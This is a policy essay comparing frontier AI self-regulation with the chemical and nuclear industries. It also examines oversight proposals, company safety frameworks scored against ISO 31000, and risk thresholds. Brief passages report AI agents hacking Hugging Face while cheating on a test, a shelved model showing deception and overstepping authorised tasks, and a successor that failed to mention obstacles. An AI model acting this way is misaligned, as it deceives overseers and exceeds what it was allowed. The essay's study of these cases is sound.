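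The same economists found the opposite for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013) estimated that Responsible Care prevented about three accidents a year for every hundred plants, a fall of 69%. This is probably because an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while the neighbours breathe most of the pollution. If so, voluntary standards should work fairly well for protecting a frontier model against theft, since the developer would lose a very expensive asset, but less well for preventing a biological attack, where nearly all the victims would be outside the company.

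Nuclear power is the usual example of self-regulation that worked. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff on loan from other companies, inspect and grade each plant about every two years. INPO keeps the grades from the public but shares them with the industry's chief executives, who can see which of their peers is putting the others at risk. A bad grade can also raise a plant's insurance premium. According to industry figures, a typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. Over roughly the same period, reactors' output rose from 56% to 88% of their maximum, according to the US Energy Information Administration.

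This evidence is weaker in one respect than the chemical studies. Every nuclear operator belonged to INPO, so there were no non-members to compare them with, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its own rules in the same years. INPO's criticism also got much of its force from the commission. *Hostages of Each Other* (Joseph Rees, 1994) describes how INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting its owner to change. In 1987 the commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the owner's board, and the company's two top executives left.

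Frontier AI has some of the conditions that helped INPO. There are few developers, and a disaster at one could bring restrictions on all of them. But American electricity companies in the 1980s could share methods without losing customers because they mostly served separate territories, while AI companies compete directly. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety staff in September 2026, wrote that many safety researchers feel "their companies are trapped in a race to build superintelligence", according to ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026).

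Competitors sometimes copy one another's safety promises. When Amodei announced that month that Anthropic would give outside evaluators much the same access as employees, OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly made the same commitment. But the chemical companies made promises too, and the record of both industries suggests that somebody has to check on developers and be able to penalize those that fall short.

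### Four designs for checking and enforcement

Four of the main American proposals from mid-2026 all include outside checks. They differ most over what happens when a check goes badly.

| Proposal | Who examines the developer | What can follow from a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Ball | Private auditors with a government licence | The company loses its certificate, and with it perhaps customers, insurance or the right to operate |
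| OpenAI | CAISI before a release; private auditors every year | The company publishes the findings and its response, but can still release the model |
| Amodei | Independent evaluators, private or public | The government can block or reverse the release |
| Rasser | A new agency with its own statute | The agency can use emergency remedies in proportion to the problem |

Ball would have the auditors check whether companies follow their own published frameworks. He prefers private auditors because they can pay more than the government, buy computing power quickly and win trust abroad. A federal agency or council would license them, and different auditors could specialise in cyberattacks, biology or automated AI research. The law could make a certificate compulsory or reward companies that have one, for instance with government contracts or some protection from lawsuits.

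Because auditors would check a company against its own written policy, a company could pass by promising very little. Ball calls this a legitimate criticism. He replies that the leading developers are currently best placed to write good frameworks, and that auditors who work inside several of them would learn which practices are best and could eventually write common standards. That is plausible, but it depends on auditors being willing to upset the companies that pay them. In its framework, Anthropic suggests that an agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, so that companies can't choose a lenient one. Ball joined OpenAI in July 2026, shortly after publishing the plan. He had disclosed the coming move and described the proposal as his own, and he had been writing about the idea for eighteen months.

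OpenAI published its own plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), on 2 June, ten days before the shutdown order. It proposed that Congress turn the features shared by the Californian, New York and Illinois laws into a national law, then stop states from regulating the same risks. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) repeated the case for this "reverse federalism" after the shutdown. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before release, once it had the staff, but could only recommend changes. If it missed its deadline, the company could release the model without penalty.

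Khan objects that this check would be weakest when CAISI was busiest. She suggests giving CAISI a limited extension when it runs late. She also doubts the need for a new industry of private assessors, because government staff could probably examine about five companies themselves. Her strongest point is that Congress could cancel state laws in a day, but the federal tests meant to replace them might take years to develop, and there might be no working rules in the meantime.

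On 10 June Amodei published a plan under which independent evaluators would test the largest models for the four severe risks, and the government could block a model that failed. He compared frontier models to aircraft, which need official approval before they carry passengers. He also asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Two days later the government shut down his company's models with no such protection in place.

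Anthropic's accompanying framework offers several ways to restrain the agency. One would let it act only on listed violations, such as a missing report or an independent evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk, and never on its own judgment of the danger. This would prevent much of the arbitrariness of June. But if someone found a serious jailbreak the week after a good evaluation, officials might be unable to act until an evaluator revised its finding. Another option, better suited to that case, would let the agency impose a temporary restriction when catastrophe was imminent. The restriction would lapse unless a court upheld it within a set period.

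Martijn Rasser, writing after the shutdown, proposes a permanent agency with emergency powers designed for AI, so that officials no longer have to rely on export law. The agency would apply the same process to every developer and work towards recognition of its results by allied countries. It would replace most ad hoc orders, but officials could still act quickly.

### Capture and burden

All four plans face the suspicion that large companies will write the rules to suit themselves. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to lock in its dominance. Smaller companies might be unable to afford the tests. Anthropic's revenue and spending thresholds would exempt start-ups, but a growing company would face the cost when it tried to cross into the top tier, as Khan says of OpenAI's plan.

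Rasser answers that the existing system is already captured. In June, one company's unverified claims were enough to take two models offline. This is a good argument against that system, but it doesn't show that an agency would resist pressure any better. Rasser accepts that the agency would need safeguards of its own.

Capture could also happen at a more technical level. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop measurements of self-improving AI together with the developers, using data they supply. Khan warns that whoever defines the benchmark "defines what counts as dangerous", whatever the law says. Government needs companies' help because they employ most of the experts, but it can publish the methods, have outsiders test them and make the final decision itself.

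A separate worry is that rules can be burdensome even when nobody has rigged them. Koonin fears that sensible-sounding documentation requirements will turn into "compliance theater", and Amodei's experience with low-value requirements suggests that this fear is justified. That experience is also a reason to let an agency drop requirements that turn out to be useless, although an agency that can easily change its rules is easier to lobby.

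### Slowing down or stopping

Other critics think standards make things worse by giving official approval to a dangerous race. They argue that a company that passes its audit can tell the public it is managing the risks while it builds something nobody can control.

Anthropic has moved some way towards this group. In June 2026 the company said the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development, as Semafor's *Anthropic calls for AI development slowdown to ensure safety* reported. In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must slow down, because AI was speeding up the development of its own successors and because a large group of OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July while trying to cheat on a test. He feared that a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months.

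Amodei had seen little sense in the 2023 proposals for a pause, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His plan was to put outside evaluators inside companies, then have companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and finally seek agreement with authoritarian governments. He said pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress.

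Some critics thought this did too little or came from the wrong person. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition made AI more dangerous but questioned whether the industry should police itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Amodei restated his position that November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that Anthropic's "race to the top", its attempt to make companies compete on safety, still involves racing to build superintelligence. He believes the best safety practice in the industry is woefully inadequate, and if so, getting every company to adopt it does not justify the race.

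On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other non-profit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the groups rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote the companies' leaders on the danger to humanity. The groups could win without anyone first writing a safety test, which is an advantage if the critics are right that nobody can write a good one. But the court would still have to decide which models count as the most advanced, and it could not bind developers in China.

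Standards don't have to favour continued AI development. If a standard requires developers to show that they can keep control of a model, and none can, it blocks every release. Whether a standard legitimises the race, as critics say, therefore depends on whether failing it prevents release. The criticism has some merit for OpenAI's plan, which lets a company release a model after a bad evaluation, but under Amodei's plan the government could block the release.

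Even a strict release test would miss much of what worries the critics, because a company can keep a model to itself and use it to build the next one. Ball's case for regulating the company as a whole is strongest here, since his auditors would examine internal use too. By November Amodei wanted to go further, and Mowshowitz reports that one of his five principles for any AI law is a speed limit to prevent fully self-improving AI. The companies can't easily agree on such a limit themselves, because a deal between competitors to slow down could break antitrust law. Amodei has suggested that the government grant them waivers.

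## How risk management works and how far AI companies follow it

Ball's auditors would hold developers to their own safety frameworks. Researchers usually judge the promises in those frameworks by comparing them with risk management in older industries. ISO 31000, the general standard, sets out the steps of risk management.

### The cycle, for a model that may help criminals

ISO 31000 has six steps: setting the scope and criteria, identifying risks, analysing them, evaluating them, treating them, and monitoring and reviewing the results. Suppose a developer is about to release a model that writes excellent code, and its staff worry that criminals will use it for ransomware attacks, which lock a victim's files until the victim pays. *Open Problems*, by Ziosi and colleagues, sketches this scenario. Some made-up figures can show how the steps fit together.

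The developer first defines what it is assessing. A model that can run commands on a network is more dangerous than the same model in a chat window, so the developer has to specify the model's tools and likely users. It also sets its criteria, including its risk tolerance, before it sees any test results. Otherwise it could easily talk itself into accepting whatever risk the finished model poses. For example, it might decide that the model may add at most $5 million to small businesses' annual losses from ransomware.

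Next, staff identify how the harm could happen. They can use a structured form of brainstorming from engineering, in which a group takes prompts such as "timing" and "amount" and asks what-if questions about each, such as what would happen if a gang opened a thousand accounts at once. Staff can also work backwards from the harm. Before a gang can lock anyone's files, it has to collect email addresses, write a convincing message and build the malicious software, and the model might help with each of these. The developer lists what it finds in a risk register, along with its assumptions and any safeguards already in place.

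Analysis means estimating how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. Suppose gangs without the model attempt 1,000 attacks a year, 5% succeed, and each victim loses $200,000. The yearly loss is 1,000 × 0.05 × $200,000, or $10 million. After testing the model on hacking tasks, staff estimate that gangs using it would attempt 2,000 attacks a year and succeed in 8% of them. The yearly loss would then be 2,000 × 0.08 × $200,000, or $32 million, so the model would add $22 million. Researchers have built nine models of cyber risk using a more elaborate version of this method, in which they break each attack into steps and estimate how much AI helps with each.

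In the evaluation step, the developer compares this estimate with its criteria. AI companies also use "evaluation" for tests of a model's abilities, which belong to analysis in ISO's scheme. An extra $22 million is over the $5 million limit, so the developer can't release the model as it stands. It could add safeguards, run more tests, sell only to customers it has vetted, or cancel the release.

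Treatment is whatever the developer does to change the risk. It might remove a source of risk by not letting the model run commands, make attacks less likely with a filter that blocks fraudulent emails, or limit the damage by warning security companies about attacks it detects. The developer then estimates the risk again. Suppose that with these safeguards gangs would attempt 1,200 attacks and succeed in 6%. The loss would be $14.4 million, which is $4.4 million more than without the model and just within the limit. But if the true success rate is 7%, the model would add $6.8 million and the developer should not have released it. Nobody can estimate such a rate to within one percentage point, so a careful developer would leave a margin for error.

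After release, the developer monitors what happens and compares it with the forecast. It can study banned accounts, victim reports and newly discovered jailbreaks. If attacks succeed more often than expected, or another company connects the model to a powerful hacking tool, the developer has to redo its analysis. Under ISO 31000, top management is accountable for the whole cycle, and a separate body oversees top management.

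### What companies have promised

Company safety frameworks look fairly complete when judged by how many common elements they contain. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed such frameworks in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) checks for nine elements in the twelve frameworks that companies had published by that December. All twelve describe safeguards for released models, some form of accountability, and a way of updating the policy. Nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for holding back a release, and eight give conditions for halting development.

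The least common element, found in seven frameworks, is a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities during tests. This would matter a great deal in the ransomware case, because testers will underestimate the danger if they don't give the model the tools a real gang would. METR recorded only whether each element was present, so a vague sentence can count as much as a detailed plan.

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) more closely compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta with ISO 31000 and related standards, including the one for medical devices. It covers these five frameworks because they were among the oldest and most established, and it does not score them.

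The companies had some good ideas that the general standards lack. Microsoft, for example, checks each model for early signs of a dangerous ability and runs deeper tests only if it finds them, which saves effort when there are many risks to cover. Google tries to test models with the kinds of tools people will probably connect to them later. But the companies rarely explained in their frameworks what they meant by risk or why they had chosen their thresholds. They also didn't make clear how test results translate into the likelihood and severity of harm. In the ransomware example, a company following such a framework would know how well the model hacks but wouldn't have the $22 million estimate.

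*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study. The researchers work at SaferAI, which rates how AI companies manage risk. They graded the same twelve companies on 65 criteria. The criteria come from a risk management framework that several of them had helped write, based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company could score from 0%, for no mention, to 100% on each criterion, and firm promises earned more than phrases like "we may consider". Two researchers did the first round of scoring and two others reviewed it.

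Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best provision that any of the twelve companies had written for each criterion.

| Part of risk management | Median score | Highest-scoring company | Score for the best provisions combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
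| Analysis and evaluation | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Treatment | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

These are the companies that published something. Six others, including France's Mistral and China's Zhipu, had promised frameworks at the Seoul summit but had not delivered them when the researchers checked. DeepSeek and Alibaba had made no such promise. Zhipu, now called Z.AI, has since worked with the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI on a framework for models that anyone can download (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*).

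Companies scored low on risk identification partly because most start from a fixed list of risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and none committed to a process for finding dangers that aren't on it. Nine of the twelve scored zero on this. Meta did best at working out how a listed danger might come about. It published specific scenarios, including one in which a model carries out every step of breaking into a well-protected corporate network without human help.

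A framework may not cover a listed danger if the harm is too small. OpenAI counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The ransomware scenario, at $22 million a year, is far below that threshold, so OpenAI would presumably deal with it under its ordinary rules against misuse. Handling smaller harms separately is reasonable, but it means a framework covers only part of a company's risk management. OpenAI also didn't say what probability of severe harm it would accept, and Stelling and colleagues found no company that stated its risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity.

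Vague wording often makes it hard to predict what a company will do. Several companies set a threshold at "meaningful uplift" (extra help to an attacker) without saying how much help is meaningful. xAI wrote that it "may" temporarily shut down a system if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". OpenAI's leadership makes all final decisions, including whether to accept residual risk. ISO 31000 would also give that decision to top management, but if the criteria are vague, outsiders can't tell whether management followed them.

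Companies described how they protect their models from theft more precisely than how they prevent misuse. Amazon scored 74% on security because it detailed its measures over nearly three pages, including the encryption standards. No company scored above 40% on safeguards against misuse, and none gave a measurable target for them, such as the share of jailbreak attempts that may succeed. A developer would need such a target to tell whether its filters had brought the ransomware risk within the limit.

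Safeguards against loss of control were weaker still, with a median score of 6%. Anthropic promised to develop an "affirmative case" that a very capable model was safe, but didn't explain how. Google DeepMind said it was researching approaches. OpenAI listed properties that would make a misaligned model less dangerous, such as being unable to carry out tasks on its own, but gave no measurable test for them. Although companies can hardly describe safeguards that nobody has invented, they could still commit firmly to stopping if a model needs one that doesn't exist. No company scored above 50% for a commitment to stop when its safeguards fall short.

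Companies also promised little monitoring after release. Nine of the twelve scored 10% or less for having a process to spot new kinds of risk once people are using a model. Anthropic earned a rare 100% for its testing schedule because it tied new tests to fixed intervals and to increases in the computing power used for training. Seven companies scored 10% or less on the same criterion.

### What a score can show

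Anthropic's score of 34% means that graders found roughly a third of what they were looking for in a document that the company replaced in February 2026. It does not measure the share of its risks that Anthropic manages. Stelling and colleagues call their criteria aspirational, and even a framework that combined every company's best ideas would have scored only 54%.

A company's practices may be better or worse than its written policy. For example, xAI had committed in its framework to sharing test results, but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. A company with careful staff but a short policy would get a low score. The choice of evidence can also change the ranking. Meta scored one point higher than Google DeepMind in this study, but AI Lab Watch, another scorecard that also uses evidence beyond the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind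 20% and Meta 5%.

The grades measure whether a company has made a commitment and how firm it is, but not whether it is a good one. A developer could score well for a clear capability threshold that is far too high to catch a dangerous model. Companies with less capable models can also make commitments more easily, since they may never have to act on them. That might help explain why G42 came third, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. The researchers disclose that SaferAI had also helped G42 write its framework.

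Nobody has shown that companies with higher scores cause less harm. The chemical companies that joined Responsible Care also had detailed codes, but they polluted no less than companies that didn't join. A similar test for AI would need data on what developers actually do, but Bengio and colleagues report that policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test and monitor their models, or how well their safeguards work.

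The scores are more useful as a guide to what outsiders could enforce. In California, a large developer that breaks its own published framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. A regulator could show fairly easily that a company had skipped a test it promised to run every six months, but would struggle to show that it had failed to do something it said it "may consider". The law therefore gives companies a reason to promise less, and a study that grades how firm each promise is can show whether they are doing so. xAI and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks during the study and made some commitments vaguer.

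### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's written policy would have been a poor guide to its most striking safety decision of 2026. On 28 September, Reuters reported that the company had dropped the October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

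OpenAI followed the middle steps of the ISO cycle properly here when it tested the model against its criteria and held it back for failing them. Yet METR's summary of OpenAI's framework from the end of 2025 lists only three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Deception is not among them, and OpenAI had scored only 30% for its safeguards against loss of control, though that was the highest score of the twelve. OpenAI's internal standard seems to have been stricter than outsiders would have guessed from the framework.

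The decision meant giving up a planned release in a very competitive market. In November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. But the setback was limited, because a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out that same month. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than the earlier GPT-6 Astra and did about as well on most other alignment tests. In two tests, it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file.

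The case shows that a developer can write alignment criteria specific enough that a commercially important model can fail them, which some critics of standards doubt. But one decision can't show how OpenAI would act if it risked losing the lead for a year by delaying a release. The company also wrote the standard, ran the tests and judged the result, and it could relax the standard before the next release.

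### Why the gaps exist

*Open Problems* (Ziosi et al.) reviews the literature on each step of the risk management cycle up to treatment and lists what remains unsolved. It sorts the problems by cause: scientists don't yet agree on an answer, frontier AI doesn't fit established risk management methods, or people agree on what to do but don't do it properly. Telling companies to do what others already know how to do can solve only the last kind of problem, so the distinction matters to anyone writing a standard.

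Testers can measure how many hacking puzzles a model solves, but they have no reliable way to turn that into the ransomware estimate, which depends on how often real attacks would succeed. Real networks have defenders who respond, and real criminals vary in skill. A standard could require every developer to publish such an estimate, but for now the figures would be partly guesswork, and two honest companies could reach very different answers about the same model.

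Older risk management methods start to fit poorly as soon as a developer tries to set the scope. Standards for AI risk assume that an organisation can identify its role, such as producer or customer. Suppose a start-up retrains the developer's model, connects it to a tool that scans networks for weaknesses, and sells the result to a bank. The start-up is now both a customer and a producer. The developer may not know that the tool exists, and the start-up may not know what the original tests covered. Someone has to write a rule that divides the work between them, because more research on the model wouldn't settle which of them has to assess the ransomware risk.

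Companies do not always do what has been agreed, and safety margins are one example. The EU's code of practice requires developers to leave room for error when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, because tests can miss abilities and users can get around safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies often leave no such margin. In the ransomware example, a company without a margin would release the model because the estimate of $4.4 million is below the $5 million limit, relying on the success rate really being 6%.

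The authors list 39 problems. They label 18 as a misfit with older methods, 12 as poor implementation and eight as missing science, and leave one unlabelled. These counts are a poor guide to which cause matters most. The authors warn that a topic with few listed problems may be one that researchers understand too poorly to describe.

The list also leaves out corporate governance, where poor implementation is easiest to see. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve companies zero for internal audit, in which staff independent of the people managing a risk check their work. Eight got zero on whether a senior executive is in charge of risk. Banks and nuclear operators have long had both, and AI companies could copy them without any new science. A standard could require both now, along with safety margins, while researchers work on better ways to predict real attacks.

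## How much risk is acceptable, and the thresholds that express it

The developer in the ransomware example began with a limit of $5 million a year in extra losses. None of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues graded had published such a limit, but older industries have them. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects several. Under American aviation rules, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely may occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year for each plant, and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those figures, an operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

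### Why companies measure capability instead

A risk threshold turns a risk tolerance into a limit on the likelihood and severity of a particular harm over a particular period, so that people can compare an estimate with it. One tolerance can produce different thresholds, although many writers use the two terms interchangeably. The United States used to set three separate limits of 30 in a million for rocket launches, one each for explosive debris, toxic gas and blast. It later replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, close to the earlier total of 90 in a million.

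A capability threshold is defined only by what a model can do, such as carrying out a whole cyberattack without human help. It does not account for how many criminals would use the model, how skilled they are, or how well their victims defend themselves.

Companies use capability thresholds because they can test a model's abilities but can't reliably turn the results into an estimate of real attacks. Such an estimate also requires intelligence about would-be attackers, most of which governments hold. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes three common kinds of test. Developers compare a new model with an older one they already consider safe, check for a skill that attackers usually lack, or have people work through a simulated attack with and without the model.

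A company that uses capability thresholds still accepts some risk, but nobody can see how much. For example, a model reaches Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks when it gives attackers enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". The company doesn't define "severe", and Stelling and colleagues scored Google DeepMind 4% for setting a risk tolerance.

A report in the Frontier Model Forum's series *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* explains how the industry body's members, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, choose capability thresholds. They start from a catastrophe and work back to the abilities that would make it easier, or start from a model's abilities and work forward. Once a model crosses the threshold, the company applies a second test to decide whether the safeguards are good enough for release. A risk tolerance would be most useful in this second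 test, but the companies' wording for it is especially vague. OpenAI asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Amazon asks whether they "appropriately mitigate" it.

Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies set a risk threshold first, use it to choose capability thresholds, and then base decisions mainly on those. A company that does this can hold cyberattacks and biological weapons to the same standard, because it measures the harm from both in deaths or dollars. If it picks each capability threshold separately, it may accept a hundred times more risk in one area than in the other without knowing.

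### SaferAI's paired indicators

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) shows how a company could connect the risk it accepts to measurable thresholds. This is the SaferAI framework that Stelling and colleagues used for their grades. A developer first states its risk tolerance, preferably as a probability and a severity per year. It then chooses a key risk indicator, which is a measurable proxy for the danger, and a key control indicator, which measures how well the safeguards work. Each indicator gets a threshold. If the model reaches the risk threshold, the safeguards must reach the control threshold, and if they can't, development stops until they do.

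In the paper's fictional example, a developer whose model solves 60% of Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, must protect the model against theft at "security level 3" to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. Any two of the tolerance, the risk threshold and the control threshold determine the third, so a company that wants to release a more capable model under the same tolerance needs better safeguards. The company can also divide the tolerance unevenly, for example by allowing more risk from coding ability than from biology.

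Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, extend the idea to several levels of expected harm, with responses fixed in advance for each.

The hard part is justifying the 60%. Campos and colleagues propose asking experts which hacking tasks a model must master before it raises a criminal group's chance of success by, for example, ten percentage points. They concede that such links are difficult to establish with current methods. The indicator can also become less useful as models improve. By mid-2026 the best models solved about 93% of Cybench, so their scores could no longer be used to distinguish between levels of danger.

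### The arithmetic

Suppose attackers make N attempts a year at some catastrophic attack. Each attempt succeeds with probability p<sub>0</sub> without the model and p<sub>1</sub> with it, and safeguards stop a share e of the added successes. For small probabilities, the model adds a yearly risk of roughly

N × (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>0</sub>) × (1 − e).

In a hypothetical case with ten attempts a year, p<sub>0</sub> = 0.00001 and p<sub>1</sub> = 0.0002, suppose the tolerance for added risk is 1 in 10,000 a year. Without safeguards, the model adds a risk of 10 × 0.00019, or 19 in 10,000 a year. To meet the tolerance, the safeguards can let through only one nineteenth of the added successes, so e must be about 95%. A developer could use that figure as its control threshold.

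But p<sub>1</sub> is an estimate of something that has never happened, and it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

| Chance of success with the model (p<sub>1</sub>) | Added yearly risk without safeguards | Share the safeguards must stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 1 in 10,000 | None |
| 0.0002 | 19 in 10,000 | About 95% |
| 0.002 | 199 in 10,000 | About 99.5% |

The same model might need no safeguards, or safeguards ten times tighter than the developer planned. The formula also assumes that the number of attempts stays the same. If the model led ten more people a year to try, the middle row would require about 97%. Even a developer that meets the tolerance exactly doubles the risk, because ten attempts at the old success rate already carried a risk of 1 in 10,000.

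### A proposal for common thresholds

Companies choose their capability thresholds separately, so a model can trigger safeguards at one company and not at another. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Matthew Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the wording of three companies' thresholds and looks for a minimum that all three could share. Each company could still set a stricter threshold.

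| Danger | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Proposed minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | None since February 2026 | Enough help to add expected harm at severe scale | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of software flaws | Sometimes completes a 32-step simulated attack |
| Biological weapons | Significant help to people with basic technical training | Help to attackers with low to medium resources | Meaningful help to novices in making known threats | None yet |
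| Automated AI research | Progress at twice the expected rate | Progress "substantially accelerating" | A generation of progress in a fifth of the usual time, for several months | Progress at five times the trend for at least three months |

The cyber proposal relies on a simulated company network in which a model has to complete 32 steps to take control. No model managed this before 2026. In April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did it in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in six of ten. OpenAI classed its model as "High", which triggered extra safeguards. Anthropic's framework had no cyber threshold, although its model succeeded more often. Under the proposed minimum, both models would have needed enhanced safeguards.

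A test like this needs a fixed computing budget, because models get further when they can work for longer. Anterola and colleagues specify one. They also require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, so that a single lucky run can't decide the result. But with the statistical method they name, one success is enough to meet that requirement. Requiring two or three successes would serve their purpose better.

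They also estimate the harm from giving the public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview. They start from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, divide it among ten types of attack, and judge how much the model would add to each. The added harm totals $67.9 billion a year. To bring it below $1 billion, safeguards would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what ordinary public access gives them. They borrow the $1 billion benchmark from California's definition of a catastrophic incident.

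The authors chose most of these inputs themselves and call the results illustrative. They also leave out any help the model gives to defenders. By their method, a model that never completed the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion in harm, nearly all of it from phishing, fraud and other high-volume crime, so the estimate gives little reason to put the threshold at the first completed attack. The authors accept this and justify the threshold instead on the grounds that completing a whole attack is a clear change in what models can do.

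For biological weapons, the three companies' wording is already similar, but Anterola and colleagues find no test good enough to support a common minimum. An attack has several stages, and its chance of success is the product of the chances at each one, so a model that makes planning easy adds little risk while the laboratory work remains very hard. Existing tests mostly measure knowledge, on which models already score near the top. Anterola and colleagues would wait for evidence that a model helps with the physical stages, though they warn that laboratory automation is making those stages easier too.

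The automated research proposal treats Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds as equivalent because both correspond to one extra year of progress. A company that doubles its pace for a year gains (2 − 1) × 1 = 1 extra year, and a company that works at five times the pace for three months gains (5 − 1) × ¼ = 1. The proposal adopts OpenAI's threshold of five times the pace. But this test considers only pace, so a company that worked at four times the trend for a year would gain three extra years of progress without crossing the threshold.

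They apply the test to Mythos Preview, using a composite of many benchmarks. Anthropic's best score had risen by 16 points in 134 days, about 2.7 times the earlier trend. That is well short of five times, but faster than the doubling in Anthropic's own threshold, which also depends on whether AI caused the acceleration.

### Who may set a tolerance for the public

Most of the people who would die in an AI-assisted attack have no say in a developer's decisions. Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the risk tolerance through a democratic process, as they do in aviation. The Frontier Model Forum also accepts that the final decision needs public discussion and cannot belong to developers alone. California's law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, but sets no maximum probability for one.

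A regulator could set a threshold by looking at the risks people already accept, such as driving, by copying another industry, or by weighing costs against benefits. Copying is the most common method, but it doesn't give one answer. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues report accepted likelihoods from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year. Weighing the benefits of AI is also difficult, since a company's revenue won't capture the value of a new scientific discovery.

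The regulator would then have to divide the tolerance among developers. If ten companies each add a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, the public faces a risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year. No company can set the others' shares, which is a strong practical reason for a public body to do it. Until one does, Campos and colleagues want each developer to publish its own tolerance so that outsiders have a figure to dispute.

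### Whether rivals' models should count

The formula above measures only the risk a model adds, which AI companies call marginal risk. The result depends on whether a developer compares its model with the tools available in a fixed year or with everything available today, including rivals' models. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviews company policies and finds them inconsistent about which baseline they mean. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its initial assessments, while Meta asked whether a model enabled anything that existing tools and models did not.

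There is a good argument for including rivals' models in the baseline against which a model's risk is judged. If criminals can already get the same help elsewhere, withholding a model protects nobody and deprives legitimate users of a tool. Anthropic made a similar argument in June, when it pointed out that weaker public models could find the same software flaws as Fable 5. A fixed baseline could also hold back careful developers without stopping careless ones.

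Small increases in risk can add up. In the invented example, suppose each new model raises each attempt's chance of success by 0.000009 over the last one. With ten attempts a year, each release adds a risk of 0.9 in 10,000 a year, which is within the tolerance. After ten releases the added risk is 9 in 10,000 a year, even though every developer has passed its own test. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep".

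GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* describes how some companies allow themselves to weaken their safeguards if a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones. To do this, OpenAI must confirm that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce it publicly, and keep stronger protections than the competitor. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

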